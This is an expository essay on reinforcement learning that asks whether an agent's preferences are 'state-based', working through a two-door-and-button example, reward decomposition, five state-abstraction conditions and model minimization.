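# Defining "state" with or without reward, and whether "preferences over states" then says anything

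## What it means for a preference to depend only on the state

A preference is Markov, or state-based, when what an agent wants next depends only on its current state and not on how it got there. A walker who wants to get home has a state-based preference, because her best route from any spot is the same however she reached it. Suppose instead that she wants to go home by a different path from the one she took out. Her preference is then not state-based if "state" means only her location, but it becomes state-based when the state also includes her outward path. The idea is used in reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error to get a high total numerical score, and in the older theory of sequential decisions in economics and control engineering.

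### Histories, states and returns

An agent interacts with its environment in steps, and at each step it observes something and then acts. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far, and a trajectory is the history of a whole run. With ten possible observation-action pairs at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of twenty steps, too many for a planner to treat separately in practice. The planner needs a shorter summary of the past, which is called the "state".

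The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) defines it by five items: a finite set of states S; a finite set of actions A; the probability T(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward R(s, a), which is a number attached to taking a in s; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans and has two states, battery high and battery low. If it searches for cans while the battery is low, then with probability β the battery stays low, and with probability 1 − β the battery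 runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. These probabilities and this reward are the same whatever the robot did earlier.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discounted return of a trajectory is its first reward, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, and the value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from there. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking a now and following the policy afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation:

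Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Q(s′, π(s′))

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and π(s′) is the action that the policy π picks in s′. If π is the best possible policy, this quantity is Q*, the optimal long-run value of the action.

Sutton and Barto say the Markov property is "best viewed as a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". A state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference for the future. If a description leaves out something that matters, we can use a fuller one, and the whole history always qualifies because it leaves out nothing. So whether a process is Markov depends on which states we choose, and the same is true of whether a preference depends only on the state.

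### Two doors and a button

An agent enters a building by the left door or the right door. Both doors open into the same room. There the agent presses a button or waits, and the episode ends. The room looks the same and the button works the same whichever door the agent used, and nothing it can observe afterwards depends on the door. That makes four possible trajectories. Here are three preferences over them, each written as a number per trajectory:

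| Trajectory | PRESS | DOOR | MATCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left, then press | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| left, then wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right, then press | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right, then wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent with PRESS cares only about the button, and an agent with DOOR cares only about having used the left door. An agent with MATCH wants to press if it came in by the left door and to wait if it came in by the right. When chance is involved, each agent prefers the option with the higher probability of a trajectory marked 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1), so the return is the sum of the rewards.

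### Preference, utility and reward

The numbers in the table are utilities, not rewards, and neither utilities nor rewards are the preference itself. Mixing up the three causes a lot of confusion about state-based preferences.

A preference is a ranking. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories, so given any two such gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. The ranking does not refer to the environment, which only limits the gambles on offer. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) deals with people choosing how much to consume over time, and it ranks pairs of a past history and a plan for the rest. Holding the history fixed gives a conditional preference, the ranking of plans that applies once that history has happened. For MATCH,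 the conditional preferences in the room are opposite, since the agent prefers pressing after the left door and waiting after the right. For PRESS they are the same after either door, and for DOOR they are too, because in the room the agent no longer cares what it does. Choices made inside the room would therefore never reveal DOOR. It shows up only in comparisons across histories, which is one reason to rank whole trajectories and not just continuations.

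A utility function assigns a number to each history so that ranking gambles over histories by their expected number gives the agent's preference order. The classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Bowling and colleagues build on, gives conditions for such a function to exist, without any reference to states, steps or sums. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness), with no cycles (transitivity). Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must leave their order unchanged (independence). And if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). A utility function exists if and only if these four conditions hold, and it is unique up to changes of scale and starting point, so giving MATCH the values 7 and −2 instead of 1 and 0 leaves the preference unchanged.

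A reward is a number for a single step, so converting utilities to rewards means dividing the utility of a whole trajectory among its steps so that the rewards add up to it. This is always possible if the reward may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues set the reward for a step equal to the change in utility when that step is added to the history, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h is the history so far, t is the new step and h·t is h followed by t. These rewards sum to the utility of the full trajectory minus the utility of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel.

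The table gives utilities only for complete trajectories, so we must also assign utilities to the half-finished ones before applying the formula. We assign the half-trajectory "left" a utility of 1 under DOOR. In every other case a half-trajectory has a utility of 0, as does the empty history. Under PRESS, pressing then earns 1 after either door and everything else earns 0. Under DOOR, entering on the left earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Under MATCH, pressing earns 1 after the left door and 0 after the right, while waiting earns 0 after the left door and 1 after the right. Assigning different utilities to the half-finished trajectories would shift reward between the door and the room, but it would change the rewards for pressing and waiting by the same amount, so under MATCH the better action in the room would still depend on the door.

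A preference over trajectories is Markov, relative to a stated set of states, if some reward that depends only on the current state and action adds up to a utility that represents it. With the obvious states, "outside" and "room", PRESS is Markov, with a reward of 1 for pressing in the room. Q* is then 1 for pressing, 0 for waiting and 1 for either door, since both lead to a room where the agent can press. DOOR is also Markov, with a reward of 1 for going left and a Q* of 0 for both actions in the room. MATCH is not, because with one reward for pressing in the room and one for waiting there, pressing cannot be better than waiting after one door and worse after the other. Splitting "room" into two states, "room by the left door" and "room by the right door", makes MATCH Markov too.

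DOOR is Markov with one room because the reward can come at the door, while the agent is still outside. If all reward had to come at the last step, the reward in the room would have to be 1 after the left door and 0 after the right, so DOOR would need two rooms, as MATCH does. The agent's preference is the same in both cases, so the number of states a preference needs depends partly on when the rewards arrive.

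*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates a task from the reward signal that conveys it. In its setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. One kind of task is an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward function captures this task if the trajectories' discounted returns come out in the same order, and Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks no Markov reward does this. Bob receives Alice's reward, whereas in the formula of Bowling and colleagues, a theorist computes the reward from a preference, which an agent can have without receiving any signal. This computed reward determines whether a preference is Markov.

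### Grouping histories into blocks

Choosing the states means deciding which histories to group together. A state abstraction is a rule for sorting states or histories into blocks, each of which counts as one state. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman write it as a function φ from the original states to the abstract ones, so two states are in the same block when φ maps them to the same abstract state.

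The building has seven histories: the empty one, left, right, and the four complete trajectories. Grouping them by where the agent is gives three blocks, "outside", "room" and "finished". Haskell's physical state is a grouping of this sort, since it keeps only the last entry of the history. Splitting "room" by door gives a finer grouping, meaning that it separates all the histories that the three-block grouping separates, and the three-block grouping is then the coarser of the two. Leaving "room" whole and splitting "finished" by whether the agent pressed also gives a grouping finer than the three blocks. Neither of these two groupings is finer than the other, because each merges histories that the other separates. The finest grouping of all puts each history in its own block, and the coarsest puts all seven in one block.

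The error introduced by merging states can be computed. When a block contains states with different rewards, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman give the block a weighted average of those rewards. Suppose we merge the two rooms of MATCH, with weight w on the left-door room and 1 − w on the right-door room. Pressing in the merged room is then worth w and waiting is worth 1 − w. At w = ½ the merged model describes an agent that is indifferent between pressing and waiting, though the real agent has a preference in each room. At any other weight it describes an agent that prefers the same action in both rooms, which is wrong for one of them. The same merger introduces no error in PRESS, because pressing is worth 1 in both rooms and the average is 1 whatever the weights.

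### Why anyone claims that preferences are state-based

Part of the reason for restricting preferences to states is practical. Abel and colleagues point out that rewards over whole histories become harder to use as the number of histories grows, whereas a Markov reward can represent the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. The other part is more philosophical. People often say that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised some utility function, and they want this to help predict its behaviour. It predicts nothing if utility can be assigned to histories in any way, because, as Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* points out, one can always give utility 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Restricting preferences to states is meant to rule out such assignments, so that some behaviour could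 refute the claim that the agent maximises utility.

Restricting preferences to states can limit which preferences explain a given behaviour. *A simple toy coherence theorem* describes a deterministic world in which only the state at some final time has value and earlier steps earn no reward. If every state is reachable from every other at each step, a policy of always staying put can be optimal only if all final states have equal value, because the agent could have moved to any of them. The result covers only a world without uncertainty, which the post calls the most important sense in which it is a toy. The post also notes that the result disappears once rewards on earlier steps are free, since one can then reward whatever the policy does. It treats coherence as a question about "utility over some specific stuff".

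The same reasoning applies to the building. Let a coin choose the door, and suppose the agent presses whenever it enters on the left and waits whenever it enters on the right. If utility attaches only to how things end, and the possible endings are "pressed" and "waited", the agent must value the two equally, because it sometimes presses and sometimes waits when facing the same choice. Its behaviour therefore disproves any claim that it strictly prefers one ending. But this argument requires both routes to lead to the same state. If the state includes the door, the agent never faces the same choice after different doors, there are four endings instead of two, and the MATCH column of the table accounts for everything it does.

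### Which histories count as the same state?

So the answer depends on whether the two ways into the room lead to one state or two, and the standard definitions disagree because only some of them use reward to define the state. Sutton and Barto describe an environment by the joint probability of the next state and the next reward, given the current state and action. Under MATCH, the probability that pressing earns 1 depends on the door, so by their definition "room" lacks the Markov property and the modeller has to split it into two states. Abel and colleagues also use a controlled Markov process, which is an MDP without the reward function. There the room can remain a single state, because each action in it has the same effect on the next state whichever door the agent used.

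Sutton and Barto give the modeller a lot of freedom in defining the state. They write that part of a state may be a memory of past sensations or even "entirely mental or subjective", and they regard the choice of representation as still more art than science. That freedom is useful to someone who wants a learning algorithm to work. In a company post with the same title as their paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) take the state space as given, for instance the coordinates of a grid, and only then ask whether a reward that depends only on the state can capture the task. Haskell also holds the physical state fixed, but uses the preference to determine what else one must remember about the past to evaluate what comes next. He calls this addition preference memory and looks for the coarsest version that suffices.

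The claim that an agent's preferences are over states is neither true nor false until we specify who decides what counts as the same state, and whether they may look at the preferences first. Someone who defines the states after looking at what the agent wants will give MATCH two rooms and call it state-based, while someone who defines them beforehand, from what the agent can observe, will give it one room and deny that it is state-based.

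## Five ways to group states by reward, value or best action

The standard way to decide which histories count as the same state in reinforcement learning starts from the reward. It aims to drop every distinction that has no effect on how much reward the agent can get, but "no effect" can mean several things. Two states might give the same rewards step by step, give the same total reward in the long run, or only share the same best action. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) reviews the groupings that earlier researchers had proposed and defines five types. A doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives formulas for all five.

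In the thesis's example, an agent has to reach the exit at the far end of a wide hallway. Its left-right position doesn't affect the best behaviour, so a map of N by M squares can shrink to M states, one for each distance along the hall.

### The five conditions

Each type is a condition that two states, s₁ and s₂, must meet to share a block. Qπ is the value of an action under policy π.

| Type | Condition |
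| --- | --- |
| Model-irrelevance | For every action a, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a). For every a and every block B, Σ T(s₁, a, s′) = Σ T(s₂, a, s′), where both sums run over the states s′ in B |
| Qπ-irrelevance | For every policy π and every action a, Qπ(s₁, a) = Qπ(s₂, a) |
| Q*-irrelevance | For every action a, Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) |
| a*-irrelevance | The same action is best in both states, and its value Q* is the same in both |
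| Policy-irrelevance | The same action is best in both states |

Model-irrelevance, which many authors call bisimulation, groups two states if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. Qπ-irrelevance requires each action to have the same long-run total reward in both states under every policy, while Q*-irrelevance requires this only under the optimal policy. Under a*-irrelevance, the states need only share a best action that is worth the same in both, and policy-irrelevance drops the requirement that it be worth the same.

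Putting each state in its own block satisfies all five conditions, so the interesting grouping of each type is the coarsest one.

Model-irrelevance is defined in terms of the blocks themselves, so two states can meet the condition under one grouping of the other states and fail it under another. A standard algorithm starts with large blocks and splits them until it reaches the coarsest grouping that meets the condition. The thesis writes policy-irrelevance as π*(s₁) = π*(s₂), which is ambiguous when a state has several best actions, because there are then several optimal policies. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005), which introduced policy-irrelevance, avoids the ambiguity by requiring only that some optimal policy picks the same action throughout the block. We use that definition.

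All five conditions use reward or a quantity computed from it. Checking model-irrelevance requires only the functions R and T, but checking Q*-, a*- and policy-irrelevance generally requires knowing which behaviour is best. Abel and colleagues point out that finding exact groupings often requires solving the whole decision problem first, which defeats the purpose of simplifying it.

### Each condition implies the next

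Any grouping that satisfies model-irrelevance also satisfies Qπ-irrelevance, provided that we read "every policy" with some care. Take a policy π that picks the same action throughout each block, and let Qₙ(s, a) be the return from the next n steps only. Then Q₀ = 0, and

Qₙ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Qₙ(s′, π(s′))

Suppose Qₙ is the same for all states in a block, as Q₀ is. The policy picks the same action throughout a block, so Qₙ(s′, π(s′)) has a single value vₙ(B) for all s′ in block B. The sum above is therefore the sum over blocks of vₙ(B) times the probability of moving into B. Two states in the same block have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each block, so Qₙ₊₁ is the same for both. By induction, this holds for every n. Qₙ approaches Qπ as n grows (or equals it once n reaches the end of the episode), so Qπ is also the same for both. *Return-Based Contrastive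 Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a stronger version, in which the whole probability distribution of the return is the same, not only its average.

The proof relies on π acting the same way in every state of a block. Li and colleagues stated their theorem for any policy, but *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that it fails for some. In its counterexample, two equivalent states lead to two further equivalent states, in which the policy acts differently. The building from the first section gives another example. Suppose each door opens onto a corridor where the agent can only walk on into the room, and the room counts as two states, one for each door. Under PRESS, model-irrelevance lets us merge the two corridors into one block and the two rooms into another. If the policy is to press after the left door and wait after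 the right, walking on is worth 1 in the left corridor and 0 in the right one, so the corridors have different values under this policy.

The simplest fix is to define Qπ-irrelevance using only policies π that act the same way in every state of a block, and from here on the term has that meaning. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) imposes the same requirement explicitly. It uses data from an old policy to estimate how well a new policy would do, and it groups states only if the new policy acts the same way in them.

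After this repair, we can no longer take π to be the optimal policy, because it might not act alike within blocks. Instead, we start from any policy that does and switch, in each state, to an action with the highest Qπ. Under Qπ-irrelevance, these values are the same throughout a block, so if we break ties the same way throughout the block, the new policy also acts alike there and we can repeat the step. Each round improves the policy unless it is already optimal, and a finite MDP has finitely many such policies, so the process reaches an optimal one. Its values are Q*, and they are the same throughout each block, which is Q*-irrelevance.

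If Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a, then the highest of these values is the same in both states and the same action reaches it, so a*-irrelevance holds. Policy-irrelevance then follows, because a*-irrelevance is the same condition with the added requirement that the highest values be equal.

The converse of each implication is false. Each row of the next table describes a small MDP in which s₁ and s₂ meet one condition but not the stricter one. Rewards are undiscounted, and the episode ends after the last reward listed.

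| Condition met | Condition failed | The MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qπ-irrelevance | Model-irrelevance | There is only one action. In s₁ it pays 1. In s₂ it pays 0 and leads to a third state, where it pays 1 |
| Q*-irrelevance | Qπ-irrelevance | Every action in s₁ pays 0 and leads to u₁, and every action in s₂ pays 0 and leads to u₂. Action a pays 1 in u₁ and in u₂. Action b pays 0 in u₁ and −5 in u₂ |
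| a*-irrelevance | Q*-irrelevance | Action a pays 1 in both states. Action b pays 0 in s₁ and 0.5 in s₂ |
| Policy-irrelevance | a*-irrelevance | Action a pays 1 in s₁ and 2 in s₂. Action b pays 0 in both |

In the row with u₁ and u₂, an optimal agent gets 1 from either starting state, while an agent that always picks b gets 0 from s₁ and −5 from s₂. So Qπ-irrelevance separates states because of mistakes that an optimal agent never makes. In the row with only one action, the agent receives a total reward of 1 from either state, but at different times. That difference in timing is enough for model-irrelevance to separate the two states.

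### The two rooms under each condition

In the building with two doors and a button, two histories end in the room, "left" and "right". For each of the three preferences, we can ask whether a given condition lets these histories share a block. DOOR needs two columns because its reward can come at the door or at the end. PRESS and MATCH keep their rewards from the first section, which all come in the room. All finished histories count as one block, since no reward follows them.

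| | PRESS | MATCH | DOOR, reward at the end | DOOR, reward at the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-irrelevance | merge | split | split | merge |
| Qπ-irrelevance | merge | split | split | merge |
| Q*-irrelevance | merge | split | split | merge |
| a*-irrelevance | merge | split | split | merge |
| Policy-irrelevance | merge | split | merge | merge |

Under PRESS, pressing gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0 whichever door the agent used, so grouping the two histories satisfies all five conditions. Under MATCH, the best action is to press after the left door and wait after the right, so grouping them violates policy-irrelevance, the weakest of the five conditions, and therefore the other four as well.

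If DOOR's reward comes at the end, both actions in the room give a reward of 1 after the left door and 0 after the right, so the value of every action also differs under every policy. Even a*-irrelevance requires two separate states for the room, because the best action has value 1 after the left door and 0 after the right. Only policy-irrelevance allows the merger, since pressing and waiting are both best actions after either door. If the reward comes at the door, both actions in the room give a reward of 0 after either door, and all five conditions allow the merger.

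The preference is the same in both DOOR columns, but under four of the five conditions, whether the two rooms count as one state or two depends on when the reward comes.

This also happens outside DOOR. Suppose the agent gets an extra reward c for entering by the left door, and both actions in the room then give c less reward if it came that way. Every trajectory keeps its total, so the preference stays the same. (In the first section's terms, c is the utility of the half-finished trajectory "left", which the table of utilities for complete trajectories leaves open.) In PRESS with c = ½, pressing gives a reward of ½ after the left door and 1 after the right. Model-, Qπ-, Q*- and a*-irrelevance now all split the room into two states, even though the agent cares only about the button. These four conditions treat the room in PRESS as a single state only when c = 0. If DOOR starts with its reward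 at the end, they treat its room as a single state only when c = 1, which moves the whole reward to the door.

Under MATCH, model-irrelevance splits the room into two states for every value of c. The same c is subtracted from the reward for both actions in the room, so the better action still depends on the door. Model-irrelevance therefore tracks a difference between the preferences, but only if we try every way of timing the reward. In this building, some timing lets model-irrelevance merge the two histories if and only if the preference is Markov relative to the states "outside" and "room".

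The timing problem does not affect policy-irrelevance, since c never changes which action is best. Of the five conditions, only this one gives a result for the room that depends on the preference alone. But a learner that relies on policy-irrelevance can go wrong, as the next part shows.

Including reward in the definition of a state can also remove distinctions that the agent can see. Luo and colleagues study tasks with an image background that changes by itself and never affects the reward, such as a video playing behind a robot. They prove that model-irrelevance allows two observations to share a block if they differ only in this background. If the walls of the room were red after the left door and blue after the right, model-irrelevance would still give PRESS one room. A state defined only by what the agent can expect to observe would instead give MATCH one room in the original building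 and PRESS two rooms in the painted one.

### What a learner loses under each condition

The usual reason for grouping states is to make learning faster, so it matters whether an agent that sees only the blocks still learns to act well. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, report the results for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of Q* for each state and action and adjusts it after every step. With blocks in place of states, the adjustment after taking action a in s, receiving r and arriving in s′ is:

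Q(φ(s), a) ← (1 − α) Q(φ(s), a) + α [r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, φ(s) is the block that contains s, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Under model-, Qπ- and Q*-irrelevance the estimates converge, and the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate is optimal in the original problem. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) gives the usual conditions for Q*-irrelevance, which are that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. This works because all the states in a block have the same Q*, so the estimate moves towards the same number on average whichever of them the learner visits.

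Under a*-irrelevance the estimates may never converge. In the small MDP where action a gives a reward of 1 in both states and b gives 0 in s₁ and 0.5 in s₂, the two states share a block, so the estimate for b becomes an average of 0 and 0.5, weighted by how often the learner takes b in each state. If the learner spends longer and longer spells mostly in one state and then mostly in the other, the average can drift back and forth for ever. Walsh and colleagues report that the estimates do converge if the learner follows a fixed policy while it learns. Singh, Jaakkola and Michael Jordan had already proved a general result of this kind, in which Q-learning on grouped states converges to the solution of an MDP built from the long-run frequencies of states within each block. Even when the estimate for b drifts, the learner still prefers a, because any average of 0 and 0.5 is less than 1. Walsh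 and colleagues report that under a*-irrelevance the resulting policy is optimal whether or not the estimates converge.

Under policy-irrelevance the learner can settle on the wrong behaviour. Jong and Stone illustrate this with four states described by two variables, X and Y. When X = 0, action a gives no reward and leads to a state with X = 1 in which both actions give 3. Action b gives 1 and leads to the other state with X = 1, in which a gives 0 and b gives 1. The best choice from X = 0 is therefore a, for a total of 3 rather than 2. Since b is a best action in both states with X = 1, policy-irrelevance allows us to ignore Y there and merge them. But a and b then lead from X = 0 to the same block, and b gives an immediate reward of 1, so the learner picks b and gets a total of 2.

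The same thing happens to DOOR if its reward comes at the end. Policy-irrelevance merges being in the room after using the left door with being there after using the right, and the merged state is worth w, the proportion of visits in which the agent came by the left door. The learner is then indifferent between the doors, although the preference is only about which door it uses. If we add 0.1 for using the right door, the learner goes right and collects 0.1, when it could have had 1 by going left. The merger does no harm inside the room, where both actions are equally good, but the learner can no longer tell that arriving by the left door was better.

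In the thesis, one table gives policy-irrelevance a value loss of zero, while a theorem says that it does not always preserve the optimal policy. Both are right because the table measures the loss of the best policy that can be defined using only the blocks, while the theorem is about finding that policy by estimating values. Under policy-irrelevance, the best such policy is always optimal, because each block has an action that is best in all of its states. But a learner or planner that estimates values may fail to find it. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work, because it compares whole policies by their returns and does not estimate the value of each state.

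Jong and Stone's remedy is to let the learner ignore the irrelevant variable only during an extended action, which may last many steps. Outside these actions, the learner sees the full state. If ignoring the variable is a mistake, the learner finds that the extended action earns less reward and stops choosing it. They test this on a simulated taxi with 500 states, each recording the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the passenger's destination. The destination is policy-irrelevant until the passenger is in the taxi.

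Ties make policy-irrelevance hard to detect from experience. In the four-state example, Jong and Stone ran Q-learning long enough to find an optimal policy but not long enough for accurate estimates everywhere. The estimates favored one action where both truly yielded 3, so Y looked relevant when it was not. They had to compare 25 runs with a statistical test to get the right answer. Ties cause a similar problem for an agent with DOOR. Once in the room, it might happen to press after the left door and wait after the right, and an observer who saw only the room would take it for an agent with MATCH.

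The clearest example of how much the groupings reduce the number of states is a grid world described by Walsh and colleagues. The agent's state consists of its coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that rises with the current colour, and another changes the counter, with a penalty of 1. Neither brings the agent any closer to a reward. If the colour and the counter each have 100 possible values, there are 10,000 combinations of them at each position. The Q*-based grouping keeps X, Y and the colour, so it has 100 states for each position, and the a*-based grouping keeps only X and Y. The policy-based grouping keeps only X, and planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy. The colour stays in the Q*-based state because it affects the penalty for an action that the agent has no reason to take. The agent's preferences therefore depend on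 the colour under Q*-irrelevance but not under a*-irrelevance, though the agent behaves the same way under both.

### Nearly equal instead of equal

Exact equality is a strict requirement, and in most environments hardly any two states would meet it. Abel and colleagues replace it with similarity, so that states may share a block if, for instance, their Q* values differ by at most a small number ε for every action. They take rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and prove limits on how much the agent loses by following the best policy for the blocks. For groupings by Q* the loss is at most

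2ε / (1 − γ)²

and for groupings by similar rewards and transitions, over |S| states, it is at most

2ε (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

With γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10, so a limit on the loss is uninformative if it is above 10. The limit for Q* is informative when ε is below 0.05, but with 100 states the limit for rewards and transitions requires ε below about 0.000055. Model-irrelevance is the strictest of the five conditions when equality is exact, but its approximate version has a much weaker guarantee because, in the proof, small errors in the predicted next state can add up over many steps. These are worst-case limits, and actual losses may be far smaller.

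Similarity is also not transitive. One state may be within ε of a second, and the second within ε of a third, while the first and third are more than ε apart, so it is unclear which blocks to form. The thesis lists an alternative that avoids this problem by dividing the range of Q* into intervals of a fixed width and merging states if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval.

Rescaling the values leaves a preference unchanged but can change which states are grouped together for a given ε. Suppose pressing is worth 0.51 after the left door and 0.49 after the right, and waiting is worth 0.49 after the left and 0.51 after the right. With ε = 0.05 the agent gets one room, which suggests that its preference is nearly state-based. Yet if we rescale so that 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1, the same preference gives exactly MATCH. The dependence on the door is small only relative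 to something else the agent cares about, such as a prize worth 1 in another part of the building.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, makes the degree of similarity adjustable during learning. His method groups actions as well as states, and it can assign a state to several abstract states with different probabilities. It balances the information the grouping keeps against the distortion it causes, with a single parameter setting how much the distortion counts. The distortion between two state-action pairs is the difference in their rewards plus a discounted distance between the states they lead to. Rosas proves that the error in the agent's values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of a learning error, which measures how far the agent still is from solving the simplified problem, and a grouping error, which comes from the simplification itself. The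 agent therefore begins with a coarse grouping and moves to a finer one once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the grouping error. When the assignment is deterministic and the distortion is zero, the method reduces to bisimulation, so this grouping also depends on the timing of rewards.

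## Where the first distinctions between states come from

Model-irrelevance requires grouped states to have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each block. The probability requirement separates two states only if their probabilities of moving to some block differ, so it cannot separate any states until there are at least two blocks. In the standard definition, differences in reward create the first blocks. Without reward, we have to choose another way to create them, and that choice determines whether the building with two doors has one room or two.

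### Splitting blocks until nothing splits

In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), Dean and Givan call a division of the states into blocks homogeneous if, for every action, states in the same block have the same probability of moving to each block. This definition does not mention reward, which comes in only through the initial partition, a first grouping that the user supplies. For a planning problem with a goal, they suggest two initial blocks, one for states that satisfy the goal and one for states that do not. For an MDP, they use the immediate reward partition, which puts two states in the same block if every action earns the same reward in both.

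From there the algorithm repeats one operation:

1. Take a block C, a block B (possibly the same one) and an action.
2. For each state in C, work out the probability that the action leads into B.
3. If the probabilities differ, replace C by smaller blocks, one for each value.

The algorithm stops when no choice of blocks and action requires a split. Dean and Givan prove that every initial partition has exactly one coarsest homogeneous refinement, and that the algorithm finds it.

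Let H be any homogeneous partition that refines the initial one. Suppose H also refines the algorithm's current partition, and the algorithm is about to separate two states because they have different probabilities of moving into a block B. Since H refines the current partition, B consists of whole blocks of H. If the two states shared a block of H, they would have the same probability of moving into each of those blocks, and therefore into B. Their probabilities of moving into B differ, so H must already separate them, and it still refines the partition after the split. By induction, H refines the partition the algorithm ends with. That final partition is homogeneous, so it is the coarsest homogeneous partition that refines the initial one, regardless of the order of the splits.

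Dean and Givan's example has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, and so eight states. The reward is 1 when A is true and 0 otherwise, which gives two initial blocks. When A is false, the chance that it becomes true depends on B, so the algorithm splits that block by B. When A is true, B makes no difference, and C never affects A or B, so the algorithm stops at three blocks.

The number of splits grows only in proportion to the number of final blocks. But when variables describe the states, as here, writing each block in its simplest form is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Dean and Givan therefore allow operations that need less computation but split more than necessary, and they prove that an optimal policy for the resulting larger model is still optimal in the original problem. A model can thus produce optimal behaviour while containing unnecessary distinctions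 between states.

### The building under MATCH

To run the algorithm on the building, we give the agent the same two actions everywhere. Outside, the agent takes the left door with action 1 and the right door with action 2. In the room, it presses the button with action 1 and waits with action 2. After the episode ends, neither action changes anything. The states are the seven histories.

An agent with MATCH succeeds if it presses after the left door or waits after the right. Suppose the initial partition puts the two successful histories in one block and the other five in another.

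| Split | Block that splits | Reason | What comes off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Empty, left, right, left-then-wait, right-then-press | Action 1 leads to success from "left" and from none of the others | "Left" |
| 2 | Empty, right, left-then-wait, right-then-press | Action 2 leads to success from "right" and from none of the others | "Right" |
| 3 | Empty, left-then-wait, right-then-press | Action 1 leads to "left" from the empty history, while the finished histories stay where they are | The empty history |

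After the third split, all five blocks are stable: outside, the room by the left door, the room by the right door, success and failure.

PRESS starts in a similar way, but the splits differ. Action 1 leads to success from both "left" and "right", so these two histories split off together and never separate. The empty history splits off next, and the result has one room. Under DOOR, "left" splits off first because both actions there lead to success, and the empty history follows. The remaining block contains "right" and the two finished histories that begin with it. This block never splits because the agent cannot succeed after using the right door, so the algorithm treats standing in that room and having finished as the same state.

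Starting from rewards instead of success changes some of this. Under MATCH, only the room offers any reward, and the rewards for pressing and waiting there depend on the door. The initial partition therefore puts "left" and "right" in separate blocks and everything else in a third. A single split removes the empty history from the third block, and the algorithm stops with two rooms. Success and failure now share a block because no reward follows either.

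### With no labels, everything is one state

Now suppose that the initial partition makes no distinctions, so all seven histories are in one block. The next history is always in that block too, so the probability of moving into it is 1 from every history and for every action, and the block never splits. The coarsest homogeneous partition of the building therefore has a single state. The same argument gives a single state for every MDP, because transition probabilities always sum to 1.

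A model with one state is a correct solution to the algorithm's problem, because it predicts perfectly which block comes next. It is useless because nobody has specified what the blocks must be informative about. That specification has to come from a label on the states, meaning anything that tells some of them apart before the splitting starts.

Labels can enter an example unnoticed. If doors are available only outside and the button only in the room, the available actions already divide the histories into outside, room and finished. The example avoids this by giving the agent two actions everywhere.

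Rewards and success both come from the preference, so PRESS and MATCH get different rooms. Observations do not. Suppose the agent sees a street, then a room, and afterwards a button that is either in or out. Grouping the histories by what the agent currently sees puts "left" and "right" together, and no split follows, because pressing leads to a pushed-in button after either door. There is one room for all three preferences. In the painted building, where the colour of the walls shows which door the agent used, there are two rooms for all three. The splitting also works backwards from later observations. If the walls are the same but each door has its own exit sign, which the agent sees only after pressing or waiting, the algorithm splits the room because "left" and "right" lead to different signs. (Defining states by everything the agent could go on to observe develops this idea.)

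The modeller can also declare some states distinct. If all seven histories count as distinct, there is nothing left to split and the building has two rooms. If only the three places count, it has one. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume the environment is described by a list of variables, such as the positions of a robot's joints. For each variable, they group two states exactly when every action gives the same probabilities for that variable's next value. This definition uses no reward, and it doesn't collapse because different values of a variable count as different from the start. In one of their tests there are three variables, each an integer from −10 to 10 that depends only on its own previous value. The grouping for one variable needs at most 21 blocks, while the full description has 9,261 states.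 In the building, a variable that records the door would keep "left" and "right" apart. A list that contains only the place would not, because the grouping can discard variables from the list but cannot add one.

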